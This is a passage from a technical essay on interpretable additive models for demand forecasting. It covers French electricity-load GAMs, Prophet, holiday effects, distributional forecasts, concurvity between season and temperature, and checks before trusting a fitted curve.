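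EDF's later models used flexible curves. Pierrot and Goude (2011), in *Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting With Generalized Additive Models*, gave each of their 48 half-hourly models a smooth function of the previous day's load. Wood and Goude use a single model with the half-hour of the day as a second input to the temperature function, so the 48 temperature curves become slices of one surface.

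Goude, Nedellec and Kong, in *Local Short and Middle Term Electricity Load Forecasting with Semi-Parametric Additive Models*, used the approach on 2,260 substations that connect France's high-voltage grid to local networks. On average, a substation supplies about 40 large customers and 16,000 small ones. They wrote one formula, and software fitted it separately for each substation and each of the 144 ten-minute slots in a day. After dropping 360 substations with too many outliers, they fitted three versions of the formula to the remaining 1,900 in 52 hours on a personal computer.

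Goude and colleagues' formula for electricity demand has terms for day type, special tariff days, holidays, time of year, smoothed temperature, and the temperature now, one day ago and two days ago. The tariff term is a single number for the roughly 20 winter days a year on which large customers pay heavy penalties for using power. Goude and colleagues also tried modelling the logarithm of demand, which makes the effects multiplicative, but saw no improvement. Separate models for different times of day fitted better than one model for the whole day and took less time to fit.

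The fitted curves differ in plausible ways between times of day and between substations. At the substation that Goude and colleagues examined closely, a fall in the current temperature seemed to raise demand more by day than by night, perhaps because people respond less to cold while asleep. At two others, demand rose at midday and after 22:00, when water heaters on off-peak tariffs switch on, but the size and shape of the rise differed between the two.

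The trend was harder to estimate. A new shopping centre can raise a substation's load suddenly, and nothing in the weather or calendar predicts it. A very cold winter also raises the average load for months, which can look like growth. Adding a trend term to the formula did not help, so Goude and colleagues estimated the trend in a separate step:

1. Add up the load by month and fit a small GAM with month and monthly temperature as inputs.
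2. Smooth what is left over with a bell-shaped average that has a standard deviation of three months. The result is the trend.
3. Subtract the trend from the ten-minute data and fit the full formula to the remainder.

Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude likewise modelled regional loads as a sum of long-, medium- and short-term parts. In the substation study, the median MAPE for 2011 fell from 8% to 6% with this trend, but the test assumed the trend was known in advance, so the improvement is what a perfect trend forecast would give.

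### What yesterday's load hides

For forecasts one day ahead, Goude and colleagues instead added yesterday's load to the original formula and got a median error of 5%. Yesterday's load reflects everything that affected demand that day, including things the model has no input for, such as a new shopping centre.

Unfortunately, it also reflects yesterday's weather. Suppose a model multiplies yesterday's departure from normal load by 0.6, and its temperature curve adds 2.0 GW at 1 °C compared with a mild evening. After a long mild spell, the temperature drops to 1 °C and stays there:

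| Cold evening | Temperature contribution (GW) | Lagged-load contribution (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Second | +2.0 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Third | +2.0 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| After several weeks | +2.0 | +3.0 | +5.0 |

A long cold spell raises demand by 5.0 GW, which is 2.0 / (1 − 0.6), but the temperature curve never shows more than 2.0 GW. On the first mild evening afterwards, the temperature term returns to zero while the lagged load term still adds 3.0 GW. An operator could easily mistake that 3.0 GW for momentum in demand, when it comes entirely from last week's heating.

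The previous day's load also includes a calendar effect, because the day before a Monday is a Sunday. The French formula therefore has seven coefficients $\beta_i$ for the previous day's load, one for each type of day. Wood and Goude go further and use four surfaces, one for each possible pair of working day and holiday. These adjustments improve the forecast but move part of the weekday effect into the lagged-load terms.

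When Obst and colleagues updated their model on data from the spring 2020 lockdown, only the lagged-load coefficients changed noticeably. Monday's fell the most and Saturday's rose, as every day came to resemble a Saturday. This fits the idea that these coefficients had reflected the usual changes in load from one day to the next. The updating method may also have contributed, because gradient steps change a coefficient in proportion to the size of its input. Loads in megawatts are far larger than spline basis values, so the lagged-load coefficients would tend to change first unless the inputs were rescaled.

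One way to use recent demand without this confusion is to apply it to the model's errors. If $m_t$ is the sum of the calendar, trend and weather terms, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_t = m_t + \varphi\,(y_{t-1} - m_{t-1})$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of yesterday's error that carries over. If the weather terms already explained yesterday's extra 5.0 GW, the correction is zero and the whole effect stays with the weather. A sudden rise that no term explains still carries over. The 2005 EDF model made short-term forecasts this way, from its errors over the previous two weeks. The weather terms must then describe the slow response of buildings by themselves, so smoothed temperature becomes more important.

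### Prophet

Taylor and Letham published Prophet in 2018 as a forecasting tool for business data, such as daily sales, that analysts could adjust repeatedly. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, summarise it as

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + e(t)$$

with a trend $g$, a seasonal part $s$, a part $h$ for holidays and other inputs, and an error $e$.

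The trend is usually a straight line whose slope can change at certain dates, called changepoints:

$$g(t) = m + kt + \sum_j \delta_j \max(0,\, t - s_j)$$

The trend line starts at $m$ with slope $k$, and the slope changes by $\delta_j$ at date $s_j$. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units a day and its daily sales grow by 100 units each year. If a changepoint after three years has $\delta = -60$, growth slows to 40 units a year, and the trend after five years is 1,380 units a day. Prophet allows many possible changepoints in the past data but shrinks most of the slope changes to nearly zero, which serves the same purpose as a smoothing penalty. The forecast continues with the last slope.

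The seasonal part is a Fourier series, which is a sum of sine and cosine waves:

$$s(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( a_n \cos\frac{2\pi n t}{P} + b_n \sin\frac{2\pi n t}{P} \right)$$

For a yearly season, the period $P$ is 365.25 days. Adding more waves lets the curve follow finer detail. With Prophet's default of ten sine and cosine pairs, the shortest wave lasts about five weeks, which is too long to reproduce a three-day peak before Christmas. Holidays therefore have their own term, in which each named holiday adds a fixed amount every year. An analyst can also give separate effects to the days around each holiday.

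These terms depend only on the date, so the analyst knows their inputs for any future day. But a standard Prophet model adds the same amount for Christmas Day whether it falls on a Wednesday or a Sunday, and it includes temperature only if the analyst supplies it. Feddersen and Cleophas also note that Prophet can miss non-linear effects and interactions, and that it fits each series separately, so it cannot use data from similar products when forecasting a product with little history.

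### Holidays and slow drift in 24 countries

In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) forecast hourly demand up to a year ahead in 24 European countries. Their model has terms for hour of day, hour of week and time of year, with surfaces that let the daily and weekly patterns change through the year.

Unlike Prophet, it adjusts the effects of holidays to the weekday. Holidays such as Good Friday always fall on the same weekday, so each has one curve over the hours of the holiday and the hours around it. Holidays such as Labour Day fall on a fixed date, and their curve is multiplied by an impact factor between 0 and 1:

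$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{usual load at this hour of the week} - \text{usual Sunday load}}{\text{average Tuesday-to-Thursday load} - \text{usual Sunday load}}$$

All the loads on the right-hand side are for the same hour of the day. Suppose 19:00 demand is usually 50 GW on Sundays, 53 GW on Saturdays and 60 GW in midweek. If the holiday curve is at −12 GW, the holiday lowers demand by 12 GW on a Wednesday, by 3.6 GW on a Saturday (a factor of 0.3) and not at all on a Sunday. Four years of data contain only four Labour Days, so estimating a separate curve for each weekday would be impossible. The impact factor lets all four contribute to one curve.

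In the fitted German model, Labour Day lowered demand by about 17 GW in 2015 and 2017 but had little effect in 2016, when it fell on a Sunday. Christmas Day lowered French demand by about 13 GW in 2015 and 2017 and had no effect in 2016, when it also fell on a Sunday. The fitted effects are also smaller for holidays that fewer people observe. All Saints' Day, a holiday for about 57% of Germans, has a weaker effect than the national holidays. In France, only about 5% of people have Good Friday off, and the penalty shrinks its curve almost to zero.

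Zimmermann and Ziel fix each holiday curve at zero on ordinary days instead of centring it, so its contribution is the change the holiday causes. A separate curve covers the period from 18 December to 6 January. They suggest adding a second such period for France, where weekday demand drops in August.

The model uses two smoothed temperatures, which take about 16 hours and almost ten days to cover half of a change in the actual temperature. Weather forecasts don't reach a year ahead, so Zimmermann and Ziel predict the smoothed temperatures mostly from the time of day and year. The temperature contribution for next January is therefore that of a typical January. The temperature terms still improved the forecasts, especially in France, perhaps because they keep an unusually cold winter in the training data from distorting the seasonal curves. In the French Christmas periods that Zimmermann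 and Ziel plotted, temperature added as much as 22 GW in 2016–17 but at most 12 GW a year earlier.

Zimmermann and Ziel capture slow economic and social change with what they call states. They first fit the model without the states and average its errors over the daytime hours of each working week. From these weekly averages, they estimate a slowly drifting level and a yearly pattern that can also change. They then refit the model with both as extra inputs, each multiplied by a curve over the hours of the day. Because the weather and calendar terms are fitted first, the states capture only what those terms leave unexplained. Zimmermann and Ziel avoided a more flexible curve for the level because it would have added a second drifting effect, making the states harder to interpret.

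The forecast holds the level constant for the whole year ahead, which made it very inaccurate after demand dropped in the spring of 2020. In most of the countries, the version without states was more accurate over the full test. Recent demand enters the model only through a correction to its errors, as in EDF's older model, so it does not compete with the weather terms.

### Interactions in a fixed order

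A retailer has thousands of series, and the effects of promotions, prices and weekdays depend on one another. Feddersen and Cleophas designed hierarchical neural additive models for this setting. The forecast is a level plus one contribution for each input that the analyst wants to see:

$$\hat{y} = \text{level} + \sum_{i} c_i \times x_i$$

One neural network estimates the level from past sales, product and store information, and the date. Each input also has its own network, which estimates its coefficient $c_i$. The analyst puts the inputs in order, for example weekday, price, promotion, holiday, and each network receives the values of its own input and those before it. The promotion coefficient can therefore depend on the weekday, but the weekday coefficient cannot depend on whether there is a promotion.

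The order of the inputs determines which one a joint effect is attributed to. Suppose a product sells 100 units on a normal weekday, 140 on a Saturday, 150 on a weekday with a promotion and 220 on a Saturday with one. If weekday comes first, the forecast for a Saturday with a promotion is 100 + 40 for Saturday + 80 for the promotion. If promotion comes first, it is 100 + 50 for the promotion + 70 for Saturday. The forecast is 220 either way, but a manager would see the promotion adding 80 units in the first case and 50 in the second. Feddersen and Cleophas recommend putting the most frequent inputs first.

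The contributions add up exactly to the forecast, as in any additive forecaster, but they don't come from fixed curves. The networks recalculate the coefficients for every forecast from recent sales, so a promotion could add 80 units this week and 60 next week, and no graph shows the rule the networks use. The authors acknowledge that this calculation is opaque, and compare it to people giving simple reasons for their decisions without knowing what happened in their brains.

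An input with a value of zero contributes nothing, which keeps explanations short. The model therefore uses the price's percentage difference from its recent average, which is often zero. But in one example from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, sales stayed high on a day with no recorded promotion in the middle of a run of promotion days. The promotion term was zero that day, so it could not raise the forecast, while a less restricted neural network correctly forecast that day's sales. Overall, the two models were about equally accurate.

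### Making the whole distribution additive

The models so far forecast an average. A grid operator who has to decide how much reserve capacity to keep also needs to know how far demand may stray from it. In 2005, Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which give each parameter of a probability distribution its own sum of curves. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two equations could be

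$$\mu = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots \qquad \log \sigma = c_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots$$

The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. If $x_1$ is temperature, then $f_1$ is the usual temperature curve and $h_1$ is the effect of temperature on uncertainty. If the baseline standard deviation is 0.8 GW, and $h_1$ is +0.35 at 1 °C and −0.20 at 12 °C, the standard deviation is 0.8 × $e^{0.35}$ = 1.14 GW on a cold evening at 1 °C and 0.8 × $e^{-0.20}$ = 0.65 GW on a mild one at 12 °C. For a forecast of 63.0 GW on the cold evening, the range that should contain demand nine times out of ten is 61.1 to 64.9 GW. For a forecast of 57.0 GW on the mild evening, it is 55.9 to 58.1 GW.

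The spread described by $h_1$ is different from the confidence band around a component curve, which shows how precisely the data determine the average effect of temperature. More data narrow that band but do not make demand on cold evenings less variable, so the spread remains.

Other parameters can describe skewness or how often extreme values occur. A curve for skewness could show, for example, that large forecast errors on cold evenings are more often underestimates than overestimates.

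Quantile GAMs fit an additive model directly to a chosen quantile, such as the level that demand should exceed only 5% of the time, without assuming a particular distribution. For this quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each gigawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each gigawatt by which it falls below it, so the best curve lies well above the average. The contributions then add up to the 95% quantile.

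Fitting the 5% quantile as well gives a second set of contributions. If a 1 °C drop in temperature adds 5.6 GW to the upper quantile and 3.4 GW to the lower one, it widens the range by 2.2 GW. But separately fitted quantiles can cross, putting the upper limit below the lower one, particularly where data are sparse.

A related method, quantGAM, builds quantile forecasts from terms for the mean and the variance. In a talk on it, Goude listed constraints such as positivity as an open issue. An ordinary sum of curves can fall below zero, which is impossible for a variance.

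Forecasters sometimes make only part of the distribution additive. *Daily peak electrical load forecasting with a multi-resolution approach* (2021) models each day's highest demand in the UK with several distributions, including an extreme-value distribution, which is designed for the largest of many values. Only the location parameter depends on the inputs. A cold day therefore shifts the whole distribution upwards without widening it, so the model cannot show how temperature affects uncertainty.

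The same model also has an unusual component that uses all of the day's temperature readings rather than their maximum or average. It looks up each reading on one surface over temperature and time of day, then adds up the results. A cold reading at 18:00 can therefore raise the forecast peak more than an equally cold reading at 04:00.

A spread term covers only the errors in its training data. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures, so a spread term fitted to the same data would leave out errors in the weather forecast. In the invented 19:00 example, a 2 °C error in the weather forecast caused a 0.8 GW error, as large as the baseline standard deviation above, so an operator who sets reserves needs to account for weather forecast errors separately.

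## When does a component mean what it appears to mean?

The French load formula has one curve for the time of year and four terms for temperature. Winter is cold every year, so either the time-of-year curve or the temperature terms can account for much of the extra winter demand, with little effect on the model's usual forecasts. Centring the curves does not prevent this, because it stops two terms from exchanging a constant but not a whole seasonal pattern.

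### Season or temperature?

Suppose $c$ is a yearly cosine, equal to 1 at the start of January and −1 at the start of July. The temperature is $T = 12 - 8c$, which gives 4 °C in early January and 20 °C in early July, and evening demand is $50 + 10c$ GW. These figures are invented, and for now the temperature never departs from its seasonal norm. Because $c = (12 - T)/8$, the seasonal swing of $10c$ is the same thing as −1.25 GW for each degree above 12 °C. The model can use either description or any mixture:

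| How the model splits the swing | Temperature slope (GW per °C) | Season curve (GW) | Forecast at 4 °C, early January | Forecast at −2 °C, early January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to temperature | −1.25 | 0 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Half to each | −0.625 | $5c$ | 60 | 63.75 |
| All to season | 0 | $10c$ | 60 | 60 |
| Opposing terms | −2.5 | $-10c$ | 60 | 75 |

All four versions fit every day in the record equally well. In a cold snap 6 °C below normal, the all-temperature version forecasts 7.5 GW more than the all-season version. The version with opposing terms is even further off, and its season curve puts the lowest demand in January.

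Statisticians call this problem concurvity, a term that Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1989. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) defines the perfect case as one where some set of curves, not all zero, plus a constant sums to zero on every observation. Here $T - 12 + 8c = 0$ on every day, so adding any multiple of the left-hand side to the model changes the graphs but not the forecasts. With real data the sum is only close to zero, so the split is determined, but poorly.

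A table of correlations between the inputs can miss the problem. In this example, the day number (1 to 365) and the temperature have almost no linear correlation, because temperature rises for half the year and falls for the other half. Siems and colleagues built a similar case using a random number and its absolute value as inputs. The two were uncorrelated, but the contributions a neural additive model learned from them had a correlation of 0.92.

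When the data don't determine the split between inputs, it depends on the fitting method. A penalised spline would attribute the whole swing to temperature, because the smoothing penalty doesn't penalise straight lines. An EBM would attribute part of the swing to each input. A neural additive model's split would depend on its random starting weights.

### How much a few years of data can settle

Real temperatures depart from the seasonal norm, and these departures distinguish the two explanations. The swing in demand is due to temperature if demand rises by 1.25 GW for each degree below normal for the date, and to the season if demand does not change.

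Suppose the departures have a standard deviation of 3 °C. The variance of temperature is then 32 from the regular yearly cycle and 9 from the departures, so only about a fifth of it helps with the split. Three years of data contain 1,095 evenings. If everything else that affects demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 GW and is independent from one evening to the next, the standard error of the temperature slope is

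$$\frac{1.5}{3 \times \sqrt{1095}} \approx 0.015 \text{ GW per °C}$$

Cold spells and model errors both last for days. If 80% of each carries over to the next day, the standard error roughly doubles, to 0.03. This is still small beside a slope of 1.25, so three years of data are plenty to determine one overall slope, provided the season curve is smooth. A season curve with a free value for every date could reproduce all the departures in a one-year record and about a third of their variance in a three-year record.

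The cold end of the temperature curve is much harder to estimate. If the departures follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of evenings are at least 6 °C below the norm. Three years would have about 25 such evenings, six of them between December and February. These six might come from only two or three cold spells, and if one fell at Christmas, the model would have to separate the effect of extreme cold from that of the holiday as well. Ten years would supply about 20 such winter evenings, but the older ones would date from when homes were heated differently.

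The same applies to the weather terms. In the formula that Obst and colleagues used, the current temperature and its smoothed versions differ mainly in the days after a change in the weather, so the data determine their combined effect better than their individual effects. The lagged-load terms also absorb part of the weather effect, as the cold-spell example in the previous section showed.

Comparing a component with a plain average of the data also does not show whether the component means what it appears to mean. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) plots both for utilities in a northern and a southern region. The fitted daily patterns only partly resemble average summer and winter days, as expected, because the temperature and autoregression terms (those that use past load) capture some of the same patterns. A mismatch between the season curve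 and last winter's average day is therefore not enough to show that the curve is wrong.

### Trend as a label for whatever moved slowly

A trend curve picks up every slow influence that has no input of its own. Suppose that over five years more efficient appliances cut average demand by 0.4 GW a year, while new heat pumps raise it by 0.6 GW a year. The trend component shows steady growth of 0.2 GW a year, which might look like the effect of a growing economy. If heat pump sales stop, the true trend becomes a fall of 0.4 GW a year, which a reader could not have predicted from the graph. The single curve also doesn't show that winter demand is growing while summer demand is falling.

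Weather can enter the trend too. If winters in the record happen to get milder by 0.3 °C a year and each degree is worth 1.25 GW, almost 0.4 GW a year of winter demand can move between the trend and the temperature curve.

Adding the missing input, such as the number of heat pumps, may not solve the problem, because that number has probably risen smoothly too. Its effect would then be hard to separate from the trend, just as the effect of temperature is hard to separate from that of season. Separating them is easier if installations sped up and slowed down at known times, or if regions adopted heat pumps at different rates and the forecaster models them together.

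### Measuring concurvity

Wood's mgcv package reports concurvity indices between 0 and 1 for each term. One of them is the sum of squares of the part of the term's fitted contributions that the other terms could reproduce, divided by the total sum of squares. In the example with 3 °C departures, a straight temperature curve would score 32/41, or 0.78. Although this is high, three years of data determined the slope well. The index measures how much the terms overlap, and more data can make up for the overlap without lowering the index.

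A low concurvity index can also mislead, because it covers only the terms already in the model. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (2025) used a GAM to model how long a reader's eyes rest on a word. One version used the word's frequency and another used a measure from a computational model of word learning. The two versions practically tied on the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity (271,583.5 and 271,584.7). Concurvity was only 0.45 for the frequency term and 0.21 for the term that replaced it, so a reader could not have learned from either index that an equally good alternative existed.

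For models without spline-based indices, such as neural additive models, Siems and colleagues use the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of components. This is easy to compute for any additive forecaster, but it can miss a component that several others reproduce together if its correlation with each of them is modest.

### Penalising concurvity

Siems and colleagues also add this average correlation, multiplied by a constant weight, to the training objective. If every pair of contributions is exactly uncorrelated, perfect concurvity is impossible. The method needs a model trained by gradient descent, so it does not fit directly into EBM software or standard spline packages.

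One of their tests used NeuralProphet, a neural relative of Prophet, with a daily and a weekly season. The default settings allow only six daily and three weekly waves, which kept the two seasons apart but fitted an artificial series poorly. With 400 waves each, the fit was almost exact, but the daily and weekly curves contained large fast oscillations that cancelled each other. The reason is that the waves in a weekly season have periods of 168 hours divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the seventh has a period of 24 hours and duplicates a daily wave. The penalty removed most of the cancellation with a small increase in error. (In this particular case an analyst could also leave out every seventh weekly wave, which removes the duplication at no cost.)

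Accuracy fell more on California Housing, a data set of house prices by district. The penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised RMSE on validation data from 0.59 to 0.66. The curves for population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out without the penalty, but were small with it. The penalty also made the importance of correlated inputs vary less across 60 models trained from different starting weights.

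Siems and colleagues argue that when two models have similar accuracy, the one with less concurvity is preferable. I think this goes too far for demand forecasting, where two correlated effects can both be real.

 

Suppose demand falls by 0.75 GW per degree and also has a seasonal part of $4c$ for lighting and holidays. The two parts have a correlation of 0.88. A strong penalty would make the model drop the season curve and steepen the temperature slope to about −1.14 GW per degree. In a cold snap 6 °C below normal, the model would then add 6.8 GW when the true effect is 4.5 GW.

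*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* raises two further objections. First, if two inputs are identical, the penalised model uses only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Second, low correlation between the curves does not guarantee separate effects, because the curves can still be related non-linearly. In a test with two inputs correlated at 0.9, stronger penalties made the curves less correlated, but they were still clearly dependent on each other.

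The same review fits neural additive models to artificial data in which three inputs affect the outcome directly. Replacing one of them with an input that merely resembles it raised the RMSE from 0.528 to 0.539, which is about as much as the results varied between training runs. The review therefore recommends giving experts several good models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to do this for GAMs with few inputs. Its algorithm approximates the set of all nearly optimal models, which a user can search for one that meets a condition, such as a curve that never rises. In the cold-snap example, an operator would see that temperature slopes from 0 to −2.5 are all possible, and would know not to rely on any one of them.

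### Heat maps that hide the curves

Pairwise terms create a separate ambiguity, which exists even when the inputs are independent. *SCAN* (2026) and Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, both illustrate it with a function that adds two inputs and their product. If the inputs are $u$ and $v$, every value of $k$ gives another way to write that function:

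$$u + v + uv = (1 - k)\,u + v + u\,(v + k)$$

With $k = 0$, the curve for $u$ slopes up. With $k = 2$, the value both papers use, it slopes down, because the pairwise term then contains an extra $2u$.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this freedom by requiring each pairwise term to average zero along every row and every column. Whatever a single input can explain must then appear in that input's own curve. The resulting decomposition is the functional ANOVA, and their purification procedure computes it from an already fitted model.

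The four-evening example with the 46 GW mild weekend evening shows the steps. Suppose a model has a baseline of 52 GW, flat curves for day type and temperature, and this heat map:

| | Cold | Mild | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | +8 | −2 | +3 |
| Weekend | 0 | −6 | −3 |

Someone looking at the flat curves would conclude that neither input matters. Purification moves the heat map's row averages into the day-type curve, which becomes +3 and −3. This leaves +5 and −5 in the heat map for weekdays and +3 and −3 for weekends. Purification then moves the column averages, +4 and −4, into the temperature curve. The heat map keeps +1 and −1 for weekdays and −1 and +1 for weekends, and no forecast changes.

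The procedure needs only one pass if the weights are equal. Otherwise it repeats the row and column steps, and the amount left to move at least halves each time.

The weights also affect the answer. If five evenings in seven are weekdays, the average gap between cold and mild evenings is 8.9 GW instead of 8, because weekdays respond more to cold. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of weights could change the size, and sometimes the sign, of effects in a model of a criminal risk score. *SCAN* uses weights that treat the inputs as independent. For temperature and time of year, that would include freezing evenings in July in the average, so weights based on the combinations in the data make more sense for load.

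Purification does not reduce accuracy, but it can make curves rougher by exposing noise that was hidden in the heat maps. How much the curves change depends on how the model was fitted. The GA2M method fits single-input curves first, so its curves usually changed little, although the curve for one blood test in intensive-care data changed noticeably. Boosted trees with two cuts each are not fitted in this order, and their curves changed much more. Purification also does not resolve concurvity, because it determines whether an effect belongs to a curve or a heat map, not whether it belongs to season or temperature.

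### Different algorithms, different curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on ten classification data sets. The four best kinds had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Their curves could still differ. In data on reoffending in Florida, a spline GAM showed a strong effect of race, while a version of the EBM that always boosts the most useful input showed almost none. The spline curve for length of stay rose steeply, but a third method showed no effect.

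The disagreement is partly due to how many inputs each algorithm tends to use. An algorithm that relies on a few strong inputs attributes to them the effects of weaker, correlated ones. Removing race from the standard EBM raised its loss by only 0.1% overall, but by 6% for the 31 Asian defendants. That group is too small for a precise figure, but the same mechanism could hide poor forecasts for a rare type of day in a load model, since a few bad holidays hardly affect the average error.

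Chang and colleagues then replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from known curves and checked which algorithms recovered them. Each algorithm tended to do best on the kind of curve it produces itself. Tree-based methods put a jump in the blood-pressure curve even where the true curve was smooth, and splines smoothed away real jumps. On a 0-to-100 score for the worst case across generators, EBMs averaged 38 and splines 35, so neither was a safe default. Of the five main methods compared, splines had the largest gap between their rank for accuracy and their rank for recovering the curves, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a spline has the right shape when the true curve may contain jumps.

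Jumps can also expose errors in the data. In intensive-care records, the EBM's curve for a measure of lung function fell sharply at exactly 332. This was the average, which was filled in for patients whose lung function had not been measured, mostly because they were healthier. The spline spread this dip over the range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk there. Replacing missing temperatures in a load record with the average could produce the same kind of dip.

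More recent work is less discouraging where data are plentiful. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four very different ways of fitting an additive model to data on about 20,000 California districts. The fitted curves nearly coincide where the data are dense but diverge in the sparse tails. The paper cautions that for strongly correlated inputs, such as average rooms and average bedrooms, the agreement may partly reflect a shared preference for smooth curves. Agreement between two smooth methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a spline and an EBM.

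Park and colleagues measured stability by how much the curves changed when the training data varied. Their networks, which satisfy the zero-average condition by construction, produced curves that varied less than those of ordinary neural additive models on all nine data sets. On California Housing, their instability score was 0.012, against 0.045 for the ordinary model. With pairwise terms, the scores were 0.035 and 0.071. On artificial data, the ordinary model with pairwise terms was worse than chance at ranking the components that truly mattered above the others.

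*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also reports more stable components than a neural additive model when the zero-average condition holds, and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports a further gain from a Bayesian version of Park and colleagues' networks. But stable components can still be wrong. An algorithm that always attributed the whole winter swing to the season would produce the same curves every time and miss every cold snap.

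### Curves beyond the data

Software draws a curve across the full range of an input, even if there are few observations at the ends. Chang and colleagues found that splines extrapolate overconfidently where there are few samples. The simplest remedy is a histogram of the input under each curve. A heat map should show the number of observations in each cell, because a surface over temperature and time of year has a value for a freezing evening in July even though the data contain no such evening.

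Confidence bands help, but they measure less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues describe theirs as showing how much a curve would change if the same model were retrained on new data. Their proof assumes that the true relationship is additive, so the bands leave out any error from a missing pairwise term. It also assumes that the density of the data never falls below some fixed level, but temperature data thin out towards the extremes.

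Standard spline bands usually treat the amount of smoothing as known. If the software has smoothed the season curve almost to zero, the band can be narrow even though a large season effect would fit nearly as well. The EBM's error bars come from 16 random splits that all draw on the same few winters, so their spread is a poor guide to how the curve would look after different weather.

Where training data has gaps, the error of smooth additive models may grow less than that of black-box models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of the middle of 40 regression data sets and tested models on the missing parts. The error of their spline-based GA2M grew less than that of LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree model. But those gaps had data on all sides, so the result may not hold for an evening colder than any on record, which has data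 only on the warmer side.

Outside knowledge can also restrict the curve. *Construction of an informative hierarchical prior for a small sample* (2011) uses the heating term from EDF's older model, with the threshold at roughly 15 °C. For short records, it takes prior information about the parameters from a longer history.

In the cold-snap example, such a restriction would rule out the all-temperature split. The temperature is above 15 °C on about 138 days a year, and demand still varies between 46 and 40 GW on those days, so the season curve must account for this variation. The winter split would remain possible unless the season curve's shape were also restricted. But any mistake in the restriction would distort the other curves, and the bands would not include uncertainty about the restriction.

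### Prediction and cause

A component can be well determined and stable without showing what would happen if someone changed the input. In Chang and colleagues' intensive-care data, the predicted risk of death dips when systolic blood pressure passes 175, 200 and 225. These are probably thresholds at which doctors treat patients more aggressively, so patients just above them do better. The dips help predict who will die, but raising a patient's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would not help.

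The estimated effect of special tariff days in the French substation model could mislead in a similar way. Suppose a tariff day cuts demand by 2 GW, and the supplier calls such days when it expects unusually high demand. If demand on those days would otherwise have been 1 GW above what the other terms explain, the model estimates a cut of only 1 GW. Its forecasts for future tariff days remain accurate as long as the supplier keeps choosing days in the same way. But a planner who used the estimate to decide whether to call an extra tariff day in mild weather would expect only half the true reduction. Shops face the same problem when they estimate the effect of promotions run in weeks that would have been busy anyway.

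Temperature is a better candidate for a causal reading, because electricity demand does not affect the weather. But cold evenings may also be dark or windy, and a temperature curve includes the effects of any such conditions that have no term of their own. Comparing cold and mild scenarios for tomorrow relies on the effect of temperature at a fixed date, which concurvity makes uncertain.

### Checks before believing a curve

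1. Plot the data under the curve, and count separate cold spells or holidays instead of rows. Half-hourly data from one cold week are still one cold week.
2. Refit the model without the input that competes most closely with this one. If accuracy hardly changes and the curve changes a lot, use only the sum of the two contributions.
3. Leave out one whole winter at a time and compare the curves. Random splits put neighbouring days in both the training and test data.
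4. Measure the errors on days when the temperature was far from normal for the date. An all-season model will be too low on cold days and too high on mild ones.
5. Purify any heat maps with weights from the actual data, then compare the curves with those from a different kind of algorithm.
6. Before using a curve for a what-if question, find out who or what set the input in the past, and whether they were reacting to expected demand.

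## Does an additive model give up accuracy on general prediction tasks?

How much accuracy an additive model gives up depends on the data, and researchers have measured the loss on hundreds of general-purpose tables, such as house prices, wine ratings and bike rentals. Many researchers assume that an interpretable model must predict less well than a black box. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between interpretable models "with limited performance" and black boxes. Additive models seem an obvious example of this trade-off because they exclude most ways of combining inputs.

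### The trade-off and its critics

In 2012, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared ways of fitting GAMs. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), they generally got the best accuracy from boosting with small, averaged groups of trees that each used one input, which is close to how an EBM works. These models still missed interactions. In their 2013 paper, Lou and colleagues added a limited number of pairwise terms, and the resulting GA2Ms were almost as accurate as the best unrestricted models on several real data sets. This suggests that most of what the single curves missed in those data involved two inputs at a time.

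*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand as showing that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a large public collection of data sets. The missing 10% can still be important. Suppose that forecasting average demand every evening gives a typical error of 10 GW, and the best model cuts this to 1 GW. A simple model with 90% of that improvement has an error of 1.9 GW, almost twice the best model's.

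Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denied that the trade-off generally exists. She argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or temperature, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones once the analyst has prepared the data well. Analysts also usually fit a model several times, correcting the data in between, and a readable model makes mistakes easier to find. For example, the dip at 332 in the lung-function curve revealed that missing measurements had been filled in with averages. A readable model could therefore produce better final predictions even if it were slightly less accurate on the original data.

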